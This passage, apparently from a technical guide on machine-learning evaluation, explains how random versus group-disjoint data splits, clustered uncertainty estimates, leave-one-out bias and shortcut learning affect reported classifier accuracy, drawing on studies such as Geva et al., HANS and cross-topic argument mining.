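For example, a classifier that is 98% accurate on repeated texts and 80% accurate on new ones would score 91% under a random split, 11 points higher than on new texts alone. If it were 95% accurate on new texts, the gap would be less than two points with the same share of repeated texts.

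The random split may still give the fairer estimate for an organization that keeps buying the same items or a site that keeps receiving reviews of known movies.

### Why the falls differ so much

The table puts the main comparisons together, with falls calculated before rounding.

| Texts | Groups | Measure | Familiar groups | New groups | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (BERT) | 73 outlets | Accuracy | 79.8% | 36.8% | 43.1 |
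| Waseem and Hovy tweets | 1,458 users | Macro-F1 | 80.3% | 61.1% | 19.2 |
| Mixed tweets | 1,746 users | Macro-F1 | 82.0% | 75.7% | 6.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,252 reviewers in training | Accuracy | 74.7% | 71.9% | 2.8 |
| Reddit anxiety posts | 86,880 authors of anxiety posts | F1 | about 90% | 89.3% | about 0.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 11,856 reviewers in training | Accuracy | 70.9% | 71.5% | −0.6 |

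The studies used different models, measures and numbers of labels, so their exact order means little. But the drops ranged from none to 43 points, which is too wide a range to come from those choices alone.

As in Karim and Hossain's simulation, accuracy falls a lot only when the group predicts the label well. An outlet's usual leaning is right for 97% of its articles, while even a generous reviewer gives some products one star. The fall also depends on how clearly the text itself indicates the label. Most reviews make it fairly clear whether the writer was satisfied, so the reviewer's identity adds little. The leaning of a news article is harder to detect, and Baly and colleagues used articles that covered the same topics from all sides, so the topic was little help. BERT therefore had few useful clues other than the outlet.

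The classifier also has to be able to recognize the group. In the anxiety data, knowing the author would probably help a lot, because someone who has posted in an anxiety forum is likely to post there again. The gap was still tiny, since 13 general features can't distinguish tens of thousands of people. BERT, by contrast, could recognize most news outlets even after Baly and colleagues had removed the outlets' names.

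The number of groups matters because a classifier can learn the peculiarities of a few groups if it has many examples from each, but has to find patterns that groups share if it has only a few examples from each of many. The count can be misleading when a few groups supply most of the examples of a label. The Waseem and Hovy collection had 1,458 users, more than the 1,252 reviewers in the Amazon training set, but a few people wrote most of the hateful tweets, so the classifier learned that label mostly from them.

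Koh and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly, using Amazon product categories as the groups. They trained BERT either on book reviews alone or on the same number of reviews drawn from books, films, household goods and electronics, then tested both versions on 23 other categories. The version trained on four categories was more accurate on 20 of the 23, usually by one to three percentage points. One of the three exceptions was the Kindle Store, which sells e-books, so its reviews are similar to the book reviews used to train the other version.

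## What does a gap between the two scores mean?

A classifier may score lower on unseen groups because it can no longer use what it learned about particular groups. It may also score lower because the unseen groups are harder, because it had less data or less varied data to learn from, or by chance. Developers can check each of these explanations, but a test on only a few groups may be too imprecise to show which ones apply.

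### Four explanations and their checks

| Explanation | How it could arise with movie reviews | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Lost group knowledge | The classifier had learned which movies people liked. | Move some reviews of the test movies into training and see whether accuracy on the rest rises. |
| Harder test groups | Reviewers of the unseen movies were more sarcastic. | Use the same test reviews for both scores. |
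| Less or less varied training data | Holding out whole movies left few horror films in training. | Train on equally many reviews in both cases, and try different sets of training movies. |
| Chance | The few test movies happened to be unusual. | Calculate the uncertainty from the number of movies, and repeat the split with other movies. |

Developers often get the two scores from different test examples, so a difference in difficulty can look like a failure to apply what the model learned to new groups. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds the heads of wheat plants in photographs. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to detect. A model would score lower on those regions even if all its training photos came from there.

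To rule this out, developers can keep the test examples fixed and change only the training data, as Baly and colleagues did with news articles. For the wheat photos, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the training data with photos from the test countries. Accuracy on those countries was 63.3% with these photos and 49.6% without them, so the countries were not simply too hard. The comparison may understate the gap, because a single model had to learn both sets of countries.

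Using the same test examples for both scores matters less when there are many groups and they are split at random. In a code-completion task, Koh and colleagues accepted different test examples for the two scores because they had thousands of code repositories, which they treated as roughly interchangeable.

A more direct way to check for lost group knowledge is to shuffle labels by whole group, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues did with voice recordings. This would work well for news outlets, since nearly all of an outlet's articles share a label. It doesn't work for movies that have both positive and negative reviews, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues left groups with mixed labels to future work.

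Researchers can also train a classifier to predict the group instead of the label. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* did this with recordings of children's movements, and its classifier identified the child every time under a random split. But a classifier that can identify the group doesn't necessarily use that information to predict the label, so the study also shuffled the labels.

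### Crowdworkers as groups

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested several of these explanations on datasets written by crowdworkers, people recruited online for small tasks. Each worker's examples form a group. A few workers often write most of a dataset, and their habits can reveal the correct answers. For instance, if one worker always made the correct answer the longest, a model could learn to pick the longest answer to that worker's questions.

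Geva and colleagues studied three datasets:

- **OpenBookQA** has 5,457 multiple-choice questions by 84 workers, each based on a scientific fact.
- **CommonsenseQA** has 11,096 multiple-choice questions by 132 workers that require everyday knowledge.
- **MNLI** has 402,517 pairs of sentences by 380 workers. The worker received the first sentence and wrote one that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The model has to decide which.

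They first trained BERT with the worker's identifier added to each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gain on CommonsenseQA may be due to chance (p = 0.12, so a useless identifier would produce a difference this large about 12% of the time). The other two gains are less likely to be due to chance, and they show that knowing the worker improves accuracy.

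BERT could often identify who wrote an example from the text alone. Geva and colleagues trained it to recognize each dataset's five most prolific workers, with a sixth label for everyone else. Its F1 for individual workers was between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. It was 0.80 for the worker who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for the workers on MNLI.

The last experiment tested BERT on examples written by workers missing from its training data. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most prolific workers in turn, then five sets of five workers who had written few examples. They compared every result with a random split of the same size, so the amount of training data can't explain the differences. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points. A negative number means BERT did worse on the unseen workers.

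| Dataset | One prolific worker held out | Five occasional workers held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five sets of occasional workers, by an average of 17 points. The largest fall, 23 points, was on a test set of only about 44 questions, so each question counts for more than two points. Results varied so much that Geva and colleagues ran each of these tests nine times, and the standard deviation for this set was 8 points. The 23-point figure is therefore rough, but chance is unlikely to explain five falls of at least 12 points.

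On the other two datasets, accuracy rose for some unseen workers and fell for others. Losing group knowledge can't raise accuracy, so the rises must have another cause, such as workers who write easier questions. Some of the falls could equally be due to workers who write harder questions.

### Moving a worker's examples into training

To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of a held-out worker's examples into the training set, and removed as many other training examples at random to keep its size the same. Accuracy on the worker's remaining examples should rise if BERT had done badly because it hadn't been trained on that worker's examples, but should change little if the examples were simply hard.

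On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five prolific workers. This took few examples, since one of the OpenBookQA workers had written about 430 questions and 10% of those was only 43. On MNLI, accuracy hardly moved, which suggests that the differences there came mostly from some workers' examples being harder than others'. BERT had also been worst at recognizing workers on MNLI, and the dataset is so large that no single worker's habits are likely to have much influence.

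A gap near zero doesn't prove that a classifier learned nothing about particular groups, unless both scores come from the same test examples. When Geva and colleagues held out the questions written by the most prolific OpenBookQA worker, accuracy was only 0.9 points below that of a random split. Yet adding some of that worker's questions to training raised it by at least 10 points. The questions must have been easier than average for a model that had seen others by the same person, so the small gap hid how much accuracy the model lost by not training on any of them.

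Geva and colleagues ran the experiment only on the prolific workers, but the falls of up to 23 points were for occasional ones, so it doesn't directly explain the largest falls. It also can't fully separate lost group knowledge from a lack of variety. For example, if only one worker wrote questions about electricity, training on some of those questions would teach the model about that worker's habits, but also about electricity, which is useful for anyone's questions.

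A developer could tell the two apart by holding out two workers who write about similar subjects, then adding only the second worker's questions to the training data before testing on the first worker's. If the score rose, that would mean the original training data had lacked variety.

### The same amount of data from different workers

Two training sets can produce different scores even when they are the same size and neither includes the test workers. For *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) collected 1,225 multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages from 73 workers. They looked for signs of low effort, such as spending little time, copying words from the passage or always writing the correct answer first.

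For each of seven measures of low effort, they trained a model on the third of workers with the strongest signs of it and tested the model on everyone else. They compared this with training on randomly chosen workers and with an ordinary random split. For each measure, all three training sets had the same number of questions, which ranged from 332 to 415 across the measures.

Averaged over the seven measures, accuracy was 85.1% after training on the low-effort workers and 87.5% both after training on random workers and under the random split. Malaviya and colleagues write that they replicated the result of Geva and colleagues, but average accuracy did not fall on unseen workers in general. One likely reason is that Malaviya and colleagues asked each worker to write no more than 32 questions, so a model could learn little about any one person.

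The 2.4-point difference between the two worker-disjoint splits depends on which workers were in the training data. Neither model had seen the test workers, so the difference can't come from one model losing knowledge of them. A developer who happened to train on low-effort workers would find a gap of this size and might wrongly attribute it to the model memorizing workers. Drawing several sets of training workers would reveal the problem.

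### Why the number of groups limits precision

The 1,200 news articles in Baly and colleagues' test came from only 12 outlets, so the test is less precise than it sounds. Once a few articles have shown whether a classifier misjudges an outlet's leaning, more articles from that outlet add little information.

Survey researchers measure this loss of information with the *design effect*. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the formula for groups of equal size:

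design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of examples per group, and ρ (rho) is the share of the total variation that lies between groups. The variation is in whether the classifier's answers are right or wrong. If ρ is 0, the classifier is equally accurate on every group and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, it gets each group either entirely right or entirely wrong, and the design effect is m. Dividing the number of examples by the design effect gives the number of independent examples that would be equally informative.

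With 100 articles per outlet and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 1,200 articles carry as much information as 1,200 / 30.7, or about 39, independent ones. Collecting more articles from the same outlets would hardly help. Even 1,000 per outlet would be equivalent to just under 40 independent articles, because the equivalent number can never exceed the number of outlets divided by ρ, or 12 / 0.3 = 40. Adding 12 similar outlets would double the equivalent number.

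BERT scored 36.8% on new outlets in the study by Baly and colleagues. If the articles were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3 points either way. With ρ at 0.3, it is about 15 points either way, from 22% to 52%. The 43-point gap is still larger than its margin of error. Even if the two scores came from separate sets of 12 outlets, that margin would be about 20 points under the same assumption.

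The effective sample size depends heavily on ρ. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values lie between 0 and 0.20, although the range is wide. The value could plausibly be higher for news outlets, since the label depends so heavily on the outlet. For Amazon reviews, the spread in accuracy between reviewers reported by Koh and colleagues implies a ρ of roughly 0.09. With 75 reviews from each of 1,334 new reviewers, the design effect is about 7.7, so the 100,050 reviews are equivalent to about 13,000 independent ones. That is still enough to estimate accuracy to within a percentage point.

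### Calculating the uncertainty from real results

Developers with actual results don't need to assume a ρ or equal group sizes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for data that come in groups. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary from one sample to another. Score each answer s as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and let s̄ be the average over all n answers. Then

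(clustered SE)² = (ordinary SE)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum covers every pair of different examples i and j from the same group, counted in both orders. If a classifier tends to get a whole group right or a whole group wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If answers within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

Miller applied the formula to tests of language models in which several questions concern the same passage. On DROP, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one, so the test's 9,622 questions about 588 passages gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions. On RACE-H, the clustered standard error was just 10% larger than the ordinary one. Miller advises researchers to report the number of groups next to the number of questions.

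If both classifiers are tested on the same articles, a developer can calculate the uncertainty of the gap from the difference in their scores on each article. Each classifier scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the developer subtracts the score of the classifier that never saw the outlet from the score of the one that did. The average of these differences is the gap, and the usual standard error formula, applied to the differences, gives its standard error. This is usually smaller than the standard error from treating the two scores as separate results, because an article that is hard for one classifier tends to be hard for the other.

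Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups. According to the paper, with 11 to 20 groups, tests that should give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. Baly and colleagues used 12 test outlets, which is within the range of 11 to 20 groups.

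Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same problem in simulations. They generated test results from a known true accuracy and counted how often different confidence intervals contained it. With small amounts of grouped data, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true accuracy less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian method did well at every sample size. It treats each group as having its own accuracy, scattered around an overall average, and estimates the average and the scatter together.

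The simulated data followed exactly the model this method assumes, which gave it an advantage. The method is still a sensible choice for a dozen outlets, where the usual formulas are known to be too optimistic.

### Resampling and repeating the split by group

Another way to estimate uncertainty is the *bootstrap*, which creates imaginary test sets by sampling from the real one. For grouped data, the developer has to sample whole groups:

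1. Draw 12 outlets at random from the 12 test outlets, allowing repeats. One outlet may appear three times and another not at all.
2. Take all the articles of each drawn outlet, as many times as it was drawn.
3. Calculate both scores and the gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

Sampling individual articles instead of whole outlets would keep about 100 articles from each outlet every time, which would hide the differences between outlets. Sampling whole outlets is easy to use with measures such as F1, which Miller's simple formulas don't cover. But it can't show what outlets outside the sample are like, and Bowyer and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow for small datasets.

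The bootstrap leaves the trained classifier unchanged, so it doesn't measure how much the results depend on which groups were chosen for training. To measure that, developers have to draw new training and test groups and train again, as Bouvier and colleagues did fifty times with their fifty products. The spread of the results shows how much they depend on the draw. Dividing this spread by the square root of fifty would be a mistake, because every split reuses the same products and the fifty results are therefore not independent.

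Testing on one group at a time gives especially unstable results. In the exchange published by Little and colleagues, Little warned that leaving out one person at a time often gives widely varying estimates, because people differ and studies include few of them. Varoquaux advised using test sets of 10% to 20% of the data and repeating the split many times. For 73 news outlets, this would mean holding out 7 to 15 each time.

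### Averaging over examples or over groups

Ordinary accuracy gives large groups more weight, whereas GU weights all groups equally. Koh and colleagues also weighted groups equally for the wheat photos, because some photo sessions had far more images than others.

Whether to average over articles or over outlets depends on the use. A news aggregator that wants to know what share of tomorrow's articles it will label correctly should average over articles, if the test set has a realistic mix of outlets. If it wants to know how well the classifier will do on the next outlet it adds, it should average over outlets. The average over outlets can be noisy if some outlets have only a few test articles.

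The two scores are comparable only if both are averaged the same way. In the earlier example of two products with 900 and 100 reviews, the same classifier scored 87% averaged over reviews and 75% averaged over products. A developer who used the first average for the random split and the second for the group-disjoint split could report a 12-point gap even if the classifier did equally well on both splits.

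### A bias from leaving out one group at a time

Leaving out one group at a time can also make the score too low, for reasons unrelated to group knowledge. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied the version that holds out a single example. Let μ be the share of positive labels among N examples, and let y be the label of the held-out example, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The share of positive labels in the training data is then

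(μN − y) / (N − 1).

Holding out an example makes its label slightly less common in the training data. With 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, holding out a positive one leaves 49 positive and 50 negative. If each review is held out in turn, a classifier that ignores the text and predicts the more common label would get every review wrong.

Real classifiers also score too low if their predictions stay close to the average label in training. Austin and colleagues tested several on random data, pooling the predictions from all folds into one AUC, which should have been 0.5. Logistic regression averaged 0.23. Random forests and nearest neighbors, which depend less on the average label, both averaged 0.48.

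The bias weakened when Austin and colleagues held out many random examples at once, because a random batch usually contains both labels. Holding out a group whose examples all have the same label doesn't weaken the bias in this way. For example, if six left-leaning and six right-leaning outlets have 100 articles each, holding out a left-leaning outlet leaves 500 left-leaning articles and 600 right-leaning ones, so 45% of the training articles are left-leaning. Holding out a right-leaning outlet instead raises that share to 55%.

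For G single-label groups of equal size, the difference between these two shares is 1/(G − 1), or 9 percentage points here, however many articles each outlet has. Holding out single articles would make the difference less than 0.1 points. The bias could therefore lower the score on unseen outlets while leaving the random-split score almost unchanged. The developer would then see a gap even if the classifier had learned nothing about individual outlets.

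The effect is small when there are many groups or the text clearly indicates the label. It disappears if every group has the same mix of labels, as in the product reviews that Bouvier and colleagues balanced. When Austin and colleagues corrected the bias in four published medical analyses, AUC rose by only 0.005 to 0.021. Across 49 small public datasets, the median rose from 0.74 to 0.81, with larger gains on harder tasks.

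They correct for this by removing a training example with the opposite label each time. For larger held-out sets, the 2024 preprint by Austin and colleagues describes removing an equal number of training examples with the opposite labels. In the example above, a developer who holds out a left-leaning outlet would drop 100 right-leaning articles from training, leaving 500 of each kind. Taking those 100 articles from all six right-leaning outlets would keep the training data varied. The developer could instead hold out one left-leaning and one right-leaning outlet together.

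Adjusting the predictions afterwards is riskier. When Austin and colleagues rescaled each fold's predictions using the predictions for its training data, one simple classifier scored well above 0.5 on random data.

### What to report

Small gaps need the most careful reporting. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* attributes its 0.7-point gap to leakage between authors. It reports an F1 of 89.34% for new authors and "90%" for the random split. If the 90% is rounded to a whole number, the gap could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2 points. The confidence interval for the main result is 0.63 points wide, nearly as wide as the gap, so chance could account for much of the difference.

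A report of a split gap should contain:

- both scores, to the same number of decimal places, and the score from always choosing the most common label
- the number of groups and examples in the training, validation and test data under each split, and the share held by the largest groups
- the mix of labels within groups, and any steps taken to balance it
- whether the two scores come from the same test examples and from equally large training sets
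- how the developers chose the settings for each score, since settings chosen for unseen groups can slightly lower the score on familiar ones
- whether the scores are averages over examples or over groups
- a confidence interval for the gap that treats groups, not examples, as the independent units
- the number of repeated group splits and the range of their results
- the result of at least one check for group knowledge, such as shuffling labels by group or moving some of the test groups' examples into training

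## Does a high score on unseen groups show that the model learned the intended task?

A high score on unseen groups shows that a classifier learned something that also works in those groups, but that may not be the intended task. The argument from the score to the task goes like this:

1. The classifier had no labeled examples from the test groups.
2. So it can't have benefited from group knowledge.
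3. It was accurate anyway.
4. So it learned the task.

Step 4 doesn't follow, because the classifier may have used a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the task is meant to measure. Some shortcuts work in every group. Step 2 can also fail, because knowledge of the training groups can still help with test groups that have different names but similar content.

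### A shortcut that holds in every group

In the exchange Little and colleagues published, Little imagined a diagnostic dataset in which all the healthy people are younger than the patients. Many measurements change with age, so a classifier could learn to recognize age instead of the disease. Putting all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set wouldn't reveal this, because the healthy people in the test set would be younger too.

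Suppose that half the people in such a dataset are patients, and that a classifier has learned nothing about the disease but can distinguish younger people from older ones 90% of the time. It would score 90% on people who weren't in its training data. At a clinic where everyone is older and half have the disease, it would label 90% of people as ill, whether or not they had the disease, so its accuracy would be 50%.

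The same can happen with movie reviews. If many reviewers on a site end with a score such as "8/10", a classifier can rely on the score alone. This works for any film on the site, including new ones, but not for posts on a site where nobody gives scores.

In general, let A be the shortcut, Y the label and S the group. If

P(Y | A, S = s) is the same for every group s,

and A is equally common in every group, then a classifier that uses only A is as accurate on new groups as on familiar ones. Its GU is 100%, whichever groups the developer holds out.

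### Sentence pairs from unseen genres

MNLI, one of the crowdsourced datasets described earlier, is a real example. A classifier judges whether the second sentence of a pair (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) took the premises from ten genres but used only five for training, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. The "matched" test set covers those five genres, and the "mismatched" set covers the other five, including fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission report.

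Williams and colleagues tested three neural networks. The simplest, CBOW, adds up representations of the words in each sentence. The BiLSTM processes the words of each sentence in order, and ESIM also compares the words of the two sentences with each other. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues later trained fastText on the hypotheses alone, without the premises, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018).

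| Classifier | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 72.3% | 72.1% |
| BiLSTM | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| CBOW | 64.8% | 64.5% |
| fastText without the premise | 53.9% | 52.3% |

The three networks scored almost as well on new genres as on familiar ones. FastText's score also fell only slightly, but it can't have been doing the intended task, since it saw only one of the two sentences. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. Dividing fastText's score on new genres by its score on familiar ones, as GU does, gives 97%.

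The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses introduced the clues. For example, they often contradicted a premise by adding a word like "no", "never" or "nothing". Williams and colleagues used the same instructions for several training and held-out genres, such as travel guides and academic books. Holding out genres therefore changed the premises but not how people wrote the hypotheses.

Different language models can also leave the same clues in data they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained classifiers on hypotheses written by one language model. The classifiers did much better on hypotheses from other language models than on human ones, so holding out one language model's data would not expose the shortcut.

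### What the unseen genres did not reveal

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI used an even simpler rule, answering that the hypothesis follows whenever all its words occur in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data and fails for only 261. According to *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020), one likely reason is that workers saved effort by reusing the premise's words when writing a sentence that follows from it.

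McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test set called HANS from sentence templates. In each of its 30,000 pairs, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but the premise implies the hypothesis in only half of the pairs. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test data. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When the hypothesis did not follow, BERT was right only 4% to 16% of the time, depending on the kind of overlap, compared with 50% for guessing. ESIM, which had done equally well on familiar and unseen genres, was right only 1% to 2% of the time on these pairs.

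HANS is harder than MNLI for people too, but people made different mistakes from the models. Crowdworkers were 75% accurate when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 77% accurate when it did not, so they weren't using the overlap rule.

BERT could also learn a better rule. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, increasing its size by about 8%, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%. Its accuracy on MNLI barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The MNLI score therefore couldn't show whether a model used the overlap rule.

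Even models trained on the same data can differ in this way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. All the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. The models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

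### Arguments about unseen topics

In argument mining, a classifier identifies sentences that give reasons for or against a position. Researchers usually test it on topics missing from the training data. In *Spurious Correlations in Cross-Topic Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and Søgaard (2021) examined what models tested this way learn. They used 25,492 sentences about eight topics, such as gun control and school uniforms, with each sentence labeled as an argument for, an argument against or no argument.

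A model based on BERT was trained on seven topics at a time and tested on the eighth. Its macro-F1 averaged 64.2%, compared with 66.5% for a similar model that had also trained on the test topic. This small gap might suggest that the model had learned to recognize arguments in general.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then used LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by removing words and measuring how the prediction changes. For each held-out topic, they sorted the 20 most influential words into categories by hand. Of these words, 62.5% were topic words, such as "guns" and "criminals". Words that signal reasoning, such as "if" and "because", were much rarer, and the list for gun control had none. The method favors frequent words because it adds up each word's contributions over all sentences, but this doesn't explain the shortage of reasoning words such as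 "if", which is also frequent.

The model had not trained on the gun-control sentences, so it can't have learned from them that "guns" indicates an argument. But it may have learned a broader shortcut, such as treating the vocabulary of any policy debate as a sign of an argument. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018), the source of the eight-topic data, had found that models relied more on topic words when they trained on sentences about the test topic.

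To test whether topic words were harmful, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues trained a second model that could use only the 67 nouns, verbs and adjectives that occurred in all eight topics, plus other kinds of words, such as "if" and "not". They tested both models on the original topics and on two other datasets, one covering 50 topics and one about vaccination.

| Test data | All words | Restricted words |
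|---|---|---|
| Held-out topic, original data | 64.2% | 50.1% |
| 50 topics from Wikipedia | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Vaccination debates | 50.4% | 56.9% |

The restricted model did much worse on the original data but better on the other two datasets. The first row isn't directly comparable with the rest, because only the original data required the models to distinguish arguments for a position from arguments against it. That distinction often depends on words the restricted model couldn't use, such as "murder" in debates about the death penalty. The 1.4-point lead on the Wikipedia data may be due to chance, but the 6.5-point lead on the vaccination data is less likely to be.

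Both models did far worse than a model that had also trained on the two new datasets and reached 81.3% and 85.6%. The datasets define arguments differently, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, the original test would have led a developer to choose the model that did worse on distant topics. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues recommend testing on such topics, or reporting the worst result over all pairs of training and test topics.

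### Groups that differ mainly in name

Two groups can have different names and still share much of their content. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call such overlap between training and test topics *topic leakage*. They studied the fan fiction used in earlier work on authorship verification, treating each fandom as a topic. When they held out fandoms at random, *Star Wars* could end up in the training set and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* in the test set. *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie* could be split in the same way.

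Their remedy is to build a smaller dataset from fandoms that are unlike each other:

1. Represent each fandom by the average of the numerical representations of its texts.
2. Start with the fandom that is least similar to the others on average.
3. For each remaining fandom, multiply its average similarity to those already chosen by its highest similarity to any one of them.
4. Add the fandom with the lowest result, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are enough.

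Including the highest similarity in step 3 helps to keep out a fandom that closely resembles one chosen fandom but none of the rest.

Sawatphol and colleagues chose 70 of about 4,000 fandoms this way and compared them with five random selections of 70. The five verification methods they tested scored between 0.1 and 2.3 points lower on the dissimilar fandoms, averaged over four accuracy measures, so leakage had inflated the scores only slightly. The ranking of the methods was also more consistent across folds, with an average correlation of 0.92 instead of 0.86, so a developer's choice of method would depend less on which fandoms were held out.

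One of the five methods was designed to fail on new topics. It hides the most common words, such as "the" and "are", and compares the two texts using the remaining words. It still scored 85.2% on the dissimilar fandoms, compared with 87.4% on the random ones. Perhaps the 70 fandoms still had too much in common. Authors may also return to favorite subjects whatever fandom they write about. Comparing the subjects of two texts would then be a shortcut that works in every fandom, and choosing less similar fandoms would not remove it.

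### Cups, mugs and animals

In *Not All Splits Are Equal*, Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect with images. They used pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, such as cats and chairs, labeled with attributes such as "has four legs". For each attribute, they trained a simple classifier on the representations from each image model they tested, including SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

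Fircă and colleagues put each kind of object entirely in either the training or the test data, even in their random split, so every test object was new to the classifier. But a classifier could still train on cups and be tested on mugs, so they tried four ways of separating similar objects. The strictest held out whole supercategories, such as all containers or all mammals.

| Split | SigLIP score | Link to supercategory |
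|---|---|---|
| Random | 45 | 0.37 |
| Similar objects identified by a language model go in training | 43.7 | 0.36 |
| Objects with the closest matches go in training | 42.8 | 0.36 |
| Whole clusters held out | 39.9 | 0.12 |
| Whole supercategories held out | 32.1 | 0.06 |

The score is F1 minus what random guessing would achieve. The last column shows the correlation, across attributes, between how well classifiers do on an attribute and how concentrated that attribute is in one supercategory, averaged over four image models. A high correlation suggests that the classifiers recognize the supercategory instead of the attribute.

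As a compromise, Fircă and colleagues sorted the objects into 100 clusters by image similarity and kept each cluster on one side of the split. Clusters are usually smaller than the 53 supercategories, so some mammals can stay in training while others are in the test set. This removed most of the link to supercategories but lowered SigLIP's score by only 5 points, compared with 13 when whole supercategories were held out. The figure of 39.9 may be slightly inflated, because they chose to use 100 clusters partly for the high score it gave.

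### Do stricter splits solve the problem?

If a classifier passes because some training groups resemble the held-out ones, the developer can reduce this leakage by holding out broader or more distant groups, such as the whole film franchise in the earlier example.

However, a stricter test may require knowledge that the training data can't supply. Some attributes in the image study occur in only one supercategory, so holding out that supercategory leaves no positive examples to learn from. Fircă and colleagues had to drop 66 of their 277 attributes because they couldn't find a suitable way to divide the objects. Similarly, a developer might hold out all horror films. "Terrifying" is often praise for a horror film, but the classifier would learn from reviews of children's films that it is a complaint. It would then misclassify some horror reviews, but these errors would not show that it had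 ignored what reviewers wrote.

Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) tested an extreme form of strict split in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*. They trained models to detect hate speech, clustered posts by the models' internal representations, and held out a region far from the rest. On posts from Reddit, new models trained on the remaining posts mostly had an F1 for hate speech between 0% and 25%, compared with about 82% under a random split.

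Models trained on such splits still did about as well as other models on separate, ordinary test data. Züfle and colleagues also found no single surface property of the posts that explained the failures. They regard the result as close to a worst case. It is useful for finding blind spots, but it gives little indication of how accurate a model will be on a new forum.

Splitting by group, however strictly, can't fix a shortcut that holds in every group. If every healthy person in a dataset is young, any test set drawn from it has the same flaw.

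### Breaking the link between shortcut and label

Researchers can expose such a shortcut by testing on data where it no longer predicts the label. In the exchange with Little, Varoquaux described researchers who wanted to predict people's age from brain scans. Older people move more in the scanner, which affects the images, so the researchers tested their model on a subset of people in which age and movement were uncorrelated. A model that had only learned to detect movement would have failed on this subset.

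GTB applies the same idea to products, and HANS applies it to word overlap. For Little's dataset, the researchers would need some older healthy people or younger patients, and would have to find them elsewhere if the dataset has none.

Varoquaux advised against training only on people who all move equally little. That would leave less training data, and movement could easily distort the model's predictions because the model would never have learned to handle it.

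Another approach is to train a limited classifier that can use only the suspected shortcut, then test the full model on the examples that the limited one got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues did this with their premise-blind classifier. The best of the three models they tested scored 76.5% on MNLI's mismatched set overall, 86.8% on the pairs that the premise-blind classifier got right, and 64.4% on the pairs it got wrong. Guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so the model had learned more than the shortcut, but its overall score overstated how much.

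Discarding the easy pairs does not remove all shortcuts from a dataset. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then occurs mostly in pairs with other labels and becomes a clue to those labels.

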